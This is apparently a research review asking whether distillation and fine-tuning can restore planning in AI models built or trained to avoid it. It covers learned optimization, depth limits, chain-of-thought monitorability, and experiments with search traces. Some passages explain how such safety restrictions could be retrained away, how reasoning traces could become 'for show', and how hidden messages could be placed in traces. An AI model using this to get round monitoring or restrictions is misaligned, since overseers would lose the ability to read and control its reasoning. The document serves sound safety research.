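# Whether Distillation and Fine-Tuning Can Restore Planning in AI Models Built Without It

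## Background: limits on learned planning and the two ways they could be undone

An AI system plans when it chooses actions by considering where sequences of them would lead. Chess programs have planned for decades, using search procedures written by programmers that generate candidate moves, evaluate the positions they lead to, and keep or extend the best. A neural network instead learns its procedure through training, which adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output scores well. Sometimes the procedure it learns is a search. Some AI safety researchers have proposed designs and training methods meant to keep networks from planning.

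Any such restriction has to keep working once other people have the model or its output. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further. If the company only sells access, customers can still train another model on the output. Few researchers have asked directly whether a limit on planning would survive either kind of training. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on chess, puzzles, mathematics and biosecurity done for other purposes.

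### Learned optimization and the case for preventing it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the worry its usual form. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, fits this definition because it searches through settings of the weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. The trained network usually does not search. When it does, the paper calls this learned optimization, or mesa-optimization.

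Suppose training rewards a network for writing out a path from the entrance of a maze to the exit. One network could store the list of turns. Another could try corridors, back out of dead ends and return the route that works. Both give the same answer on the training maze, but if a wall is moved to block that path, the stored turns fail while the searching network finds a new route. Hubinger and colleagues argued that in a long maze, the list of turns takes more room to describe than a general search procedure does, so a training process with a bias toward short descriptions might produce the searching network even if it only ever saw one maze.

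Whether a network meets this definition depends on the computation inside it. Good results alone don't prove that it does, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for anything.

A network that searches poses a safety problem because it has its own objective, which training shapes only indirectly, by rewarding results. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, since both goals lead to the same behavior in the training mazes. In a building with blue doors, it might walk competently to a red object that is not a door. They call making the learned objective match the training objective "inner alignment", and they note that developers might not have to solve this problem if they could stop networks from becoming optimizers, which is the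 appeal of restricting planning.

They suggested several features that should make learned optimization less likely:

- Narrow tasks. Search pays when situations vary and most of them are new, a trade-off they also sketched in a toy model.
- Limited capacity. A smaller or less expressive network can represent fewer algorithms, so training is less likely to find one that searches.
- A penalty on computing time. Search uses time whenever the network runs. A penalty pushes that work back into training, which then stores ready-made rules of thumb.
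- No stored state. A network that cannot save intermediate results has to finish its whole computation before it produces an output.
- Hard-coded search outside the network. If programmers supply the search and the network supplies only the evaluations, the network gains less by learning to search for itself.

The paper offered no experiments to support these hypotheses. Two of the proposed limits also carry risks. Tight capacity pushes training towards compact solutions, and a search procedure is compact. The paper calls a time penalty "a double-edged sword" because, if a searching network arises anyway, the penalty favours one that pursues a proxy for the intended objective that is quick to compute.

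Later work counts against the last two items. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prunes those that hit obstacles. They present this as proof that agentic learned optimizers exist. The Sokoban network stores state between steps, unlike the chess network that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. That network, part of the engine Leela Chess Zero, sees a single position and answers in one pass through 15 layers. On hard puzzles that Leela solves, a simple probe of the network's internal activity could still identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Leela also uses the network within a hand-written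 search, which by the 2019 reasoning should have reduced the need for look-ahead inside the network.

### Four places to put a restriction

A restriction can act on a model's architecture, training objective, or training data, or on the finished model. Many of the examples below were aimed at something other than planning, so they show how each kind of restriction works more than how well it would limit planning.

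The main architectural limit today is depth. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Information can return from late layers to early ones only through tokens already written. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of basic operations a model can run between one readable token and the next. For a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, this length grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of the internal vectors. For a recurrent network, which passes hidden state from token to token, it grows as (L + T) log D, so a longer text allows a longer hidden computation. They add that, if widely believed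 conjectures in complexity theory hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a sequence of choices. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends such architectures, other things being equal, because long reasoning then has to appear in the model's chain of thought, where people can read it. Cost is a reason to choose otherwise. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model to run tokens repeatedly through the same block of layers with no text in between, a method that in some studies cut computing needs by 50% to 90%. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that Astra's depth was still within a factor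 of two of GPT-4's, according to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Several of the critics Kahn spoke to were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself.

Restrictions on the training objective remove the reward for foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, even one that arrives many steps later. Under the method in *MONA* (2025), training scores each action only by its immediate reward, and the foresight comes from an overseer's approval, which can take long-term effects into account. The Scientist AI proposal goes further. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its predictions. *AI Safety*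 (2026) places the planning in a scaffold, an outside program that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions for the predictor to assess. This is close to the 2019 idea of putting search outside the network. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent, and an earlier account of the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), lists deliberate modification among the ways it could become agentic.

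Developers can also leave material out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. It is much less clear what developers would delete to keep out planning, because people explain their plans in novels, recipes, court records and chess columns, without the labels that identify viral genomes.

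The remaining option is to train a model normally and suppress the ability afterwards, for instance by unlearning, which is further training to remove specific skills or knowledge. Suppression has held up worst against people who retrain the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

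### Distillation and fine-tuning

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a machine translation paper, describes the version that matters most here. A developer trains or obtains a teacher, runs it on a collection of inputs, and records its outputs. The developer then trains the student to reproduce those outputs token by token. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the outputs can include its reasoning traces as well as its answers.

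The student's training minimizes an imitation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_N are the N tokens of the teacher's response, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is all the teacher's tokens before it. θ is the student's weights, and P_θ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's actual next token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign turns the sum into a penalty. With natural logarithms, a token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the student gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Gradient descent then changes θ to reduce the total. As *Lifelong Language Knowledge Distillation* (2020) points out, the loss is the ordinary one for training a language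 model, with the teacher's text as the target.

The formula does not include how the teacher arrived at its tokens, so a student can lower the loss either by learning the teacher's procedure or by finding a different one that produces the same tokens. This accounts for much of the difficulty in interpreting the later evidence.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Supervised fine-tuning repeatedly computes the same imitation loss on a set of example outputs and adjusts the model's existing weights to reduce it. The examples may come from people, a conventional program or another model; in the last case the fine-tuning is also distillation. Reinforcement learning needs no examples. The model produces several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires a way to score attempts, and the model must sometimes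 succeed, or there is nothing to reinforce.

### What circulates: weights or outputs

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can choose a new objective and new data for further training. A developer's promise never to reward foresight covers only its own training run. A limit on depth is harder to undo, because changing the weights adds no layers. Sheffield and colleagues define their version of the measure so that prompting, distillation and reinforcement learning leave it unchanged. But someone with the weights can also remove the depth limit by changing the architecture, for example by feeding the model's final hidden state back in as its next input in place of a token. And since reinforcement learning doesn't require a teacher, released weights are open to retraining even if no other model plans.

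Training on a model's collected outputs doesn't require access to its weights, and the person copying can train any student model they like, but the teacher must be able to plan. If every capable model obeyed the restriction, their outputs would contain no planning to copy. At present there are many possible teachers, including DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The teacher also doesn't have to be a neural network. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on records of searches by simple hand-written solvers. Such solvers exist only for problems that someone has already stated precisely, such as chess or arithmetic puzzles, so they are a narrow substitute for a general planner.

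Someone can also combine the two routes by downloading a restricted open-weight model and fine-tuning it on the outputs of an unrestricted one. Most of the relevant experiments use roughly this setup. Sheffield and colleagues see a risk that even a student whose architecture stays shallow might learn abilities from a deeper teacher that it would not have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in its reasoning trace.

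### What "restored planning" can mean

In the strictest sense, restored planning means search inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give a workable test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which requires the network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to influence its actions. Weaker signs of planning are easier to find. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 language models with 14 billion or more parameters settle on a later word before they write the words leading up to it, but representing a word in advance falls short of comparing alternatives.

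A model can also search in writing, using its reasoning trace to list candidate steps, judge them and backtrack. This appears to be far easier to learn. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models on graphs in which several equally long branches leave a central point, asking which branch leads to a given endpoint. Models that had to answer at once, and were trained only on the final answer, learned to plan at most five steps ahead, though the strategy they learned then worked on problems of up to eight steps. Models taught to write out the backtracking solved twenty-step problems after 20 training updates. The limit on silent planning is probably not architectural, since small networks in earlier work managed at least 15 steps in one pass after training on easy and hard cases together. The models lacked a way to discover the strategy from right and wrong answers alone,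 and a teacher might provide one.

The loosest sense is imitating a planner's choices without any search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. Their best network scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in online blitz games against humans, but it was weaker than Stockfish in the researchers' own tournament, where it rated 2299 to Stockfish's 2711. They also trained networks to copy Stockfish's chosen move directly, using the imitation loss above with a single action in place of a string of tokens.

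These outcomes call for different verdicts on a limit aimed at internal search. If a developer caps a network's depth, a student that learns to search in writing leaves the cap intact, because each pass is as shallow as before and the long computation runs through the text. The cap has succeeded if it was meant to keep reasoning readable, but failed if it was meant to prevent a system that pursues objectives by planning, even though measured depth is the same in either case. By contrast, a pure imitator may have no learned objective in the 2019 sense, yet it can act nearly as well as the planner it copied in familiar situations. It should do worse in unfamiliar ones, as the network with the stored turns does when a wall moves.

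Training a network to imitate a planner can also produce internal search. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a version of Leela distilled from a planner through supervised training on an earlier model's search results. They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does, using information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Watching a model play is not enough to determine whether it looks ahead, because, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues from a chess network, learned preferences can override look-ahead that is running normally.

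The evidence first has to show whether planning passes from teacher to student, and in which of these senses. It also has to separate teaching from elicitation, which brings out an ability the student already had. It has to show how many examples, how much computing time and how much money it takes to bring planning back to a given level, and whether the recovered ability carries over to kinds of problem that the training examples left out. Where a developer has removed an ability on purpose, the evidence has to show how much retraining the removal withstands before it fails.

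## What theory says about how cheaply planning can be recovered

### A toy model of when search pays

The toy model that Hubinger and colleagues sketched in 2019 treats training as a budget. Training can spend the budget on tuning a network's response to each situation, or on building a network that searches for a response when the situation arises. The unit is a bit of "optimization power". One bit halves a set of candidates, so ten bits narrow about a thousand candidates down to one. In the model, training settles on the amount of search

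$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

- N is the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy.
- P is the optimization power that training has to spend, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the finished network applies by itself in each situation. A network with x = 0 does no search.
- f(x) is the part of P that training uses up in producing a network capable of x bits of search. It cannot exceed P.
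- x* is the value of x that makes the whole expression largest, which is what "arg max" means.

A greater variety of situations favors search, because what is left of the training budget must be divided among all N situations, while the network can use all of x on the current one.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. Suppose f(x) = c·x², where a larger c makes search harder to build, and take N = 100 and P = 10,000. The expression then peaks at x = N/(2c). The quadratic and the reading of c below are illustrations added to their model.

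| c | Best x | Training spent on search, f(x) | Tuning left per situation | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 99.75 | 100.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 250 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 |

Without any search the total would be 100. At c = 100, search adds a quarter of a bit, so there is almost nothing to gain from learning it in training. At c = 1 it adds 25 bits. A restriction on planning can be read as raising c, and a supply of ready-made search traces as lowering it, since a model trained on them doesn't have to discover how to search. On this reading, a developer who raises c makes search not worth learning in one training run, but it may still be worth adding for anyone who has an easier way to build it.

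The best x depends on the ratio of N, the number of situations, to c, as long as the budget is large enough. With c still at 100, increasing N tenfold brings x back up to 5. So fine-tuning on a wide enough mix of tasks could offset a tenfold increase in c without using any traces.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes questionable simplifying assumptions. It assumes that every situation needs a completely distinct policy and that f is independent of N. Nobody has measured f for a real network, so the model can indicate the direction of an effect but not its size. They also note that x has a maximum, because a network has limited computing power when it runs. A cap on depth is easier to understand as lowering that maximum than as raising c, and easily obtained traces do not change the maximum.

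### Serial computation and written steps

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can compute in one pass, because a step that needs an earlier result must run in a later layer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, one pass cannot solve one of the simplest planning problems, which is deciding in general whether any route connects two points in a network of one-way streets.

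Written tokens lift the limit by carrying late results back to the first layer. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds, depending on how many tokens the model may write for an input of length n:

- If the number grows like log n, the gain is slight, and the one-way street problem stays out of reach under the same kind of conjecture.
- If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that updates one of a fixed set of states at every input symbol.
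- If it grows like n², a transformer can solve the one-way street problem.
- If it may grow like any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the proof that transformers can simulate a computer, the transformer writes one token for each step the computer takes. The proof assumes an idealized form of attention and a small change to the usual architecture. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

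*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that holds for a transformer with any weights. Its main test amounts to following an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing, so the content of the tokens matters on this task. Models that wrote nothing could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, even though their training had supplied the correct orientation at every position. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler tokens help on some tasks but leave a transformer inside TC⁰.

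Retraining does not remove this limit on a single pass, and He and colleagues apply the same bound to students distilled from a model that writes out its reasoning, if the student has to answer immediately. The limit does not apply to search in text, which a shallow network can continue for as long as it can keep writing. A developer could limit output length on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose their own limit.

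The limit on what a model can compute in one pass may also be less restrictive in practice. The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without bound, and eight layers were enough to follow a list of 110 rotations. Comparing branching plans is harder than following such a list, but large language models have many more than eight layers and may well be able to solve some planning problems of a useful size in one pass.

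### Learning from steps and learning from answers

Training still has to find the right weights, a difficulty that Hubinger and colleagues call "reachability." Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a search procedure may not improve performance until most of it is in place. This may explain why the models that Xu and colleagues trained on final answers alone could carry out longer plans than they could discover.

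Learning theorists study this difficulty through parity, the question of whether a count is odd or even. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) analyzes a version in which the count covers only the 1s in a secret half of the input bits. For example, if the input is 10100110 and the secret positions are 1, 3, 4 and 6, the bits in those positions are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Three of them are 1s, so the answer is "odd".

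A learner that sees only inputs and answers has to find the right four of eight positions, which means choosing among 70 possible sets. A guess with three of the four positions right agrees with the true answer on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with none right, so the learner can't tell when it is getting closer. With 32 bits and 16 positions to find, there are about 600 million sets.

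Now suppose a teacher writes out the steps: the parity of positions 1 and 3 (even), then of positions 4 and 6 (odd), then of those two results together (odd). This splits the hard problem into a short series of easy ones, because each label depends on only two input bits or two earlier labels. For the first label, even a 32-bit input has only 496 pairs to consider.

Wies and colleagues proved that, with labels for the intermediate steps, a simple recurrent network learns the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the number of bits. Without those labels, gradient descent needs exponentially many updates. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training updates. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*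 (2026) finds a similar contrast for parity over all the input bits. Its bound on the error grows linearly with length when the steps are written out and exponentially when they are not.

The positive half of the result by Wies and colleagues extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, which includes finding a route on a map. The teacher labels the output of each gate in a circuit that computes the function. These labels are far more complete than any reasoning trace a language model writes, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few labels would be enough. For parity, the negative half covers only gradient descent that uses the full data at each update. They cite other work showing that the usual version, which samples the data, can learn parities from a specially constructed starting point. A downloaded model also starts far from random, so hardness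 results for untrained networks may not apply to it.

These results count computing steps. Another line of work counts examples, and asks whether longer reasoning takes more of them to learn. According to Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, it need not if the learner sees every token: the number of examples then has a limit that does not depend on the length of the reasoning. If the learner sees only final answers, the number can grow with length at almost any rate up to linear. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, gave a simple method that achieves the best possible rate for two-symbol alphabets:

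$$n = O\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here n is the number of complete traces, ε is the share of new problems on which the student may get any token wrong, and δ is the chance that training fails to reach that standard. The VC dimension, d, measures how many different rules the student could represent. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that those rules could label yes or no in every possible combination. The formula doesn't include the length of the trace. The method trains several models on random resamples of the traces and takes a majority vote at each token. Altabaa and colleagues show that a single model can then learn to imitate the vote, using extra prompts that the original teacher doesn't have to answer.

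If this carried over to language models, a plan of ten thousand tokens would take no more demonstrations to copy than a plan of ten. But the proof assumes that the teacher always produces the same trace for the same prompt, and that the student can represent a rule that produces each token from the visible ones before it. The second assumption may fail if the teacher is deeper than the student, because the teacher may do computation between tokens that the student cannot reproduce. It also fails when a company shows customers only a summary of the reasoning, because the rule that produced the full trace may not fit the summary.

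Mixing traces from different sources can also increase the number of examples needed. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports an experiment on 100-bit parity in which the traces processed the bits in different orders, as if they came from different teachers. The number of examples a transformer needed grew almost in proportion to the number of bits that determined the parity, but hardly changed when all the traces used the same order. Learning from the mixed traces still took fewer examples than learning without traces.

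Reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher, can also build on worked examples that are too rare for imitation alone. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits, with the steps written out in a quarter of the examples. After about ten million examples, the models' most likely answers were still no better than guesses. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction as many examples. The models had already learned to write out the steps and did so in about a quarter of their sampled attempts. Those attempts were correct, while attempts that skipped the steps were correct half the time, so rewarding correct answers elicited the written method by making it more common.

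In a simplified setting, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this recipe works in polynomial time unless worked examples are exponentially rare. If p is the share of worked examples in the data, the number of rounds of reinforcement learning grows only with log((1 − p)/p). Reducing p from one in four to one in a thousand multiplies that logarithm by about six. If planning behaves like parity, a developer who hoped to keep it out of a model by filtering the data would have to remove nearly every worked example.

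### Errors that compound

Research on imitation learning, which trains systems to copy an expert's actions, gives a reason to expect copied planning to be fragile. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a student's own actions determine what it sees next. The student trains on situations the expert got into, so after a mistake it may find itself somewhere the expert never went, with no examples to guide it, and make more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε at each step in the expert's situations, the gap between its performance and the expert's over T steps can grow like T²ε, rather than the Tε one might expect.

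Distillation has the same mismatch, because the student trains on the teacher's earlier tokens but continues from its own when it runs.

Take a student that makes an error on 1% of steps, independently each time. The chance of 100 faultless steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the student never recovers from its first error, it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average. If it recovers immediately, it spends one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this arithmetic around to ask how long a task a model can finish. With accuracy p on each step and no correction, the length at which it succeeds with probability s is

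$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For even odds of success, that gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy therefore greatly increase the length of plan a model can complete, so a student that fails on long plans may be only slightly less accurate at each step than one that can finish them. The paper also shows that neither assumption holds for real models, because their accuracy per step changes over a long task and they sometimes correct themselves.

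If the student above notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. A student sees examples of recovery when it trains on search traces that include dead ends and backtracking, but not when it trains on the winning moves alone. Recovery also depends on the task, since a model can abandon a bad line of reasoning in its notes, but an agent that has deleted the wrong file may be unable to restore it.

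*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) makes this precise. Let T be the number of steps, ε the student's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and u the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The student's extra loss is then at most uTε. Where an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u stays small and this bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps. To lower the error rate, the paper's method, DAgger, lets the student act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation that came up, and adds the answers to the training data. Someone could do the same with a student's half-finished plans, but only with continuing access to the teacher model, not with a fixed archive of its outputs. Even with that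 access, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case querying the expert in this way does no better than plain copying.

Compounding error is compatible with the finding that long traces take no more examples to learn than short ones, because the two results hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step and let the task grow. Altabaa and colleagues fix the number of traces, and a longer trace contains more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the length rises. A student that has learned the teacher's exact rule makes no errors at any length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation with the logarithmic loss, the kind that distillation uses, can avoid the quadratic penalty when the student can represent the expert's policy. How much errors compound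 therefore depends largely on whether the student has learned the procedure or a rough substitute for it, which the loss alone does not determine.

### From theorems to a recovery cost

A developer who wants assurance that a restriction will last needs a lower bound, which is a proof that nobody can restore planning with less than a stated amount of data or computing. Most of the learning results above are upper bounds, which give an amount that is enough under favorable conditions. The hardness results for parity are lower bounds, but they apply to learners that see only answers, so they don't cover a student that also sees traces.

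The upper bounds also don't predict how much training is needed in practice. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the formula would require billions of demonstrations. But Xu and colleagues needed only 20 training updates to teach models to backtrack in writing. Those models had already learned from enormous amounts of text how to follow a list, refer back to an earlier item and try again, whereas the theorems assume a learner that starts without such knowledge.

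The learning theorems also assume that the student's test problems come from the same source as its training examples, so they do not show whether a model that learned to search from maze traces would plan a delivery route or a cyberattack.

How much retraining a real recovery takes depends heavily on how much information about planning the restriction left in the weights, which none of these formulas include. A model that was never trained on planning problems, one that learned to plan and then had the ability suppressed, and one that is too shallow to plan in a single pass could all fail the same test but need very different amounts of retraining. There is also a proof that even removing information from a model does not guarantee slow recovery.

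## Experiments with search traces and plans made by solvers

A solver is a conventional program that searches by fixed rules. When a solver is the teacher, researchers know exactly which states it examined and in what order, and they can choose how much of that record to give the student. A network trained from scratch on this data has no earlier abilities for the training to bring out, so any searching it does was learned from the data. Experiments in which one language model teaches another have neither advantage.

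### Networks trained on written-out searches

The Stream of Search experiments used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a small case with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. A depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before trying another, starts with 2 × 5 = 10. That leaves 3 and 10, which give 13 or 7, so the search goes back to the beginning. It tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to dead ends at 11 and 1. Then it tries 2 + 3 = 5, and 5 + 5 makes 10. A stream of search is this whole process written out as text, including the dead ends.

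Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 of these streams with 12 simple search strategies, on problems with four starting numbers. Only about 57% of the streams reached the target. They trained one 250-million-parameter model on the streams and another of the same design on optimal solutions to all 500,000 problems. The model trained on streams solved 51% of new problems, and the model trained on optimal solutions solved 26%.

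Part of that gap arises because a model that writes out a search gets many attempts, and the test counted a problem as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the output. But search is useful because it allows many attempts, and the model had to do all of it unaided, including the arithmetic, where it made about two mistakes per problem. It scored slightly below the average of the solvers that had produced its training data. It didn't copy any one of them, since even its largest overlap in states visited, with a depth-first strategy, was 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical.

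Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own successful attempts, or with a reward for correct and short ones. The improved models solved 36% of the training problems that the solvers' searches had failed to solve, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) also found that a model trained on depth-first traces departed from the original search after reinforcement learning, making a different number of mistakes on each problem. A crude solver can therefore be enough for a student model's initial training, as long as something can check the student's answers afterwards.

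Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A∗*, used a better teacher, the A* search algorithm. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the cost remaining, and it explores the position with the lowest total next. The researchers logged every position A* added to the list or explored, with both costs, and put the final plan after this trace. They trained networks of 15 million to 175 million parameters from scratch, some on the trace and plan together and some on the plan alone.

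The traces made the training sequences 10 to 100 times longer, but the students needed fewer sequences. In mazes, networks trained on traces found optimal plans more often than a larger network trained on ten times as many examples that contained only plans. On more than 90% of the test mazes, the networks trained on traces wrote traces thousands of tokens long with no wrong tokens.

That result is an exception to the worry about compounding errors, probably because of how the traces were designed. Lehnert and colleagues built them so that the next token always follows from the ones already visible. Altabaa and colleagues assume nearly the same thing in their proof that learning from long traces takes no more examples than learning from short ones. A language model's reasoning trace may not meet that condition.

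The network could also become more efficient than the solver it learned from. For Sokoban, the researchers had a trained network generate many traces for each training puzzle, then trained on those that were shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal plan. The final model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles optimally, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program that produced the original traces.

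These experiments are the clearest evidence that traces can teach a network to write out a search when it previously could not. They are much weaker evidence about planning in general, because each student was tested only on the kind of puzzle it had trained on.

### Corrupted traces

A student can improve after training on traces without learning the procedure in them. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on A* traces and used a separate program to check whether the students' traces followed the algorithm. Some students reached correct plans after writing invalid traces. The researchers then paired each training problem with a trace from a different problem. Students trained on this mismatched data did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and in some cases better, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

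A mismatched trace contains no information about how to solve the problem it is paired with, so the students can't have improved by learning how A* solves that problem. It isn't clear what helped them instead. Writing extra tokens may give a network more room to compute, whatever the tokens are. Yet when He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler in their rotation task, accuracy fell to chance. The results may differ because the rotation task was too long for the network to solve without writing down intermediate results, while the planning problems were not.

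Lehnert and colleagues' maze networks produced exact copies of long A* traces. These copies are better evidence of a learned procedure than puzzle scores are, because each line of a trace depends on calculations that the student has to get right. Without such a check, improved planning could come from a procedure quite different from the one the student writes out. This matters for any restriction that relies on people reading the reasoning trace, because a student could regain planning while its written search remained largely for show.

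### Finished plans and scores without the search

Many teachers output only their decisions. A task in Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) shows how little a student may learn from these. As in Xu and colleagues' graphs, several arms lead out from a center, but here the student must write the whole path to the end of one arm. The input lists the graph's connections and specifies that endpoint.

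Suppose a graph has two arms, 7→3→9→2 and 7→5→1→8, and the network must give the path from 7 to 8. A person could start at 8 and follow the arrows backwards. During ordinary training, however, the network predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. Given 7 and 5, it can find the 1 by looking up the connection that begins at 5, and it can find every later node the same way. Only the choice between 3 and 5 requires looking ahead, and by then the network has learned to predict the other nodes without doing so. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) calls this lookup shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

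*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that once a network has perfected the shortcut, learning to choose the right arm is at least as hard as learning parity, the problem that learners without intermediate steps could not solve in the theoretical work. More examples don't seem to solve this, since *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) still describes next-token models as struggling in a setup with 200,000 training graphs.

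Changing the training works much better. In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), standard training reached about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing between two arms. Training the network to predict hidden tokens from the text on either side of them reached 100%. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) instead changed the training data by inserting a subgoal from later in the path before the path itself. Models trained this way could solve graphs with two arms of length ten after writing their own subgoal.

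A company that shows its customers only finished plans withholds something useful. But a subgoal is just a later part of the plan, so anyone who has the plan can move that part to the front before training a student model on it.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small transformer can learn to search a graph at all, given practically unlimited, well-chosen examples. It can when the graphs are small. They analyzed the trained network and found that it works on all the nodes at once. For each node, the network keeps a set of the nodes reachable from that node, and it enlarges these sets at every layer. The number of nodes it can search grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a moderate cap on depth is unlikely to rule out search.

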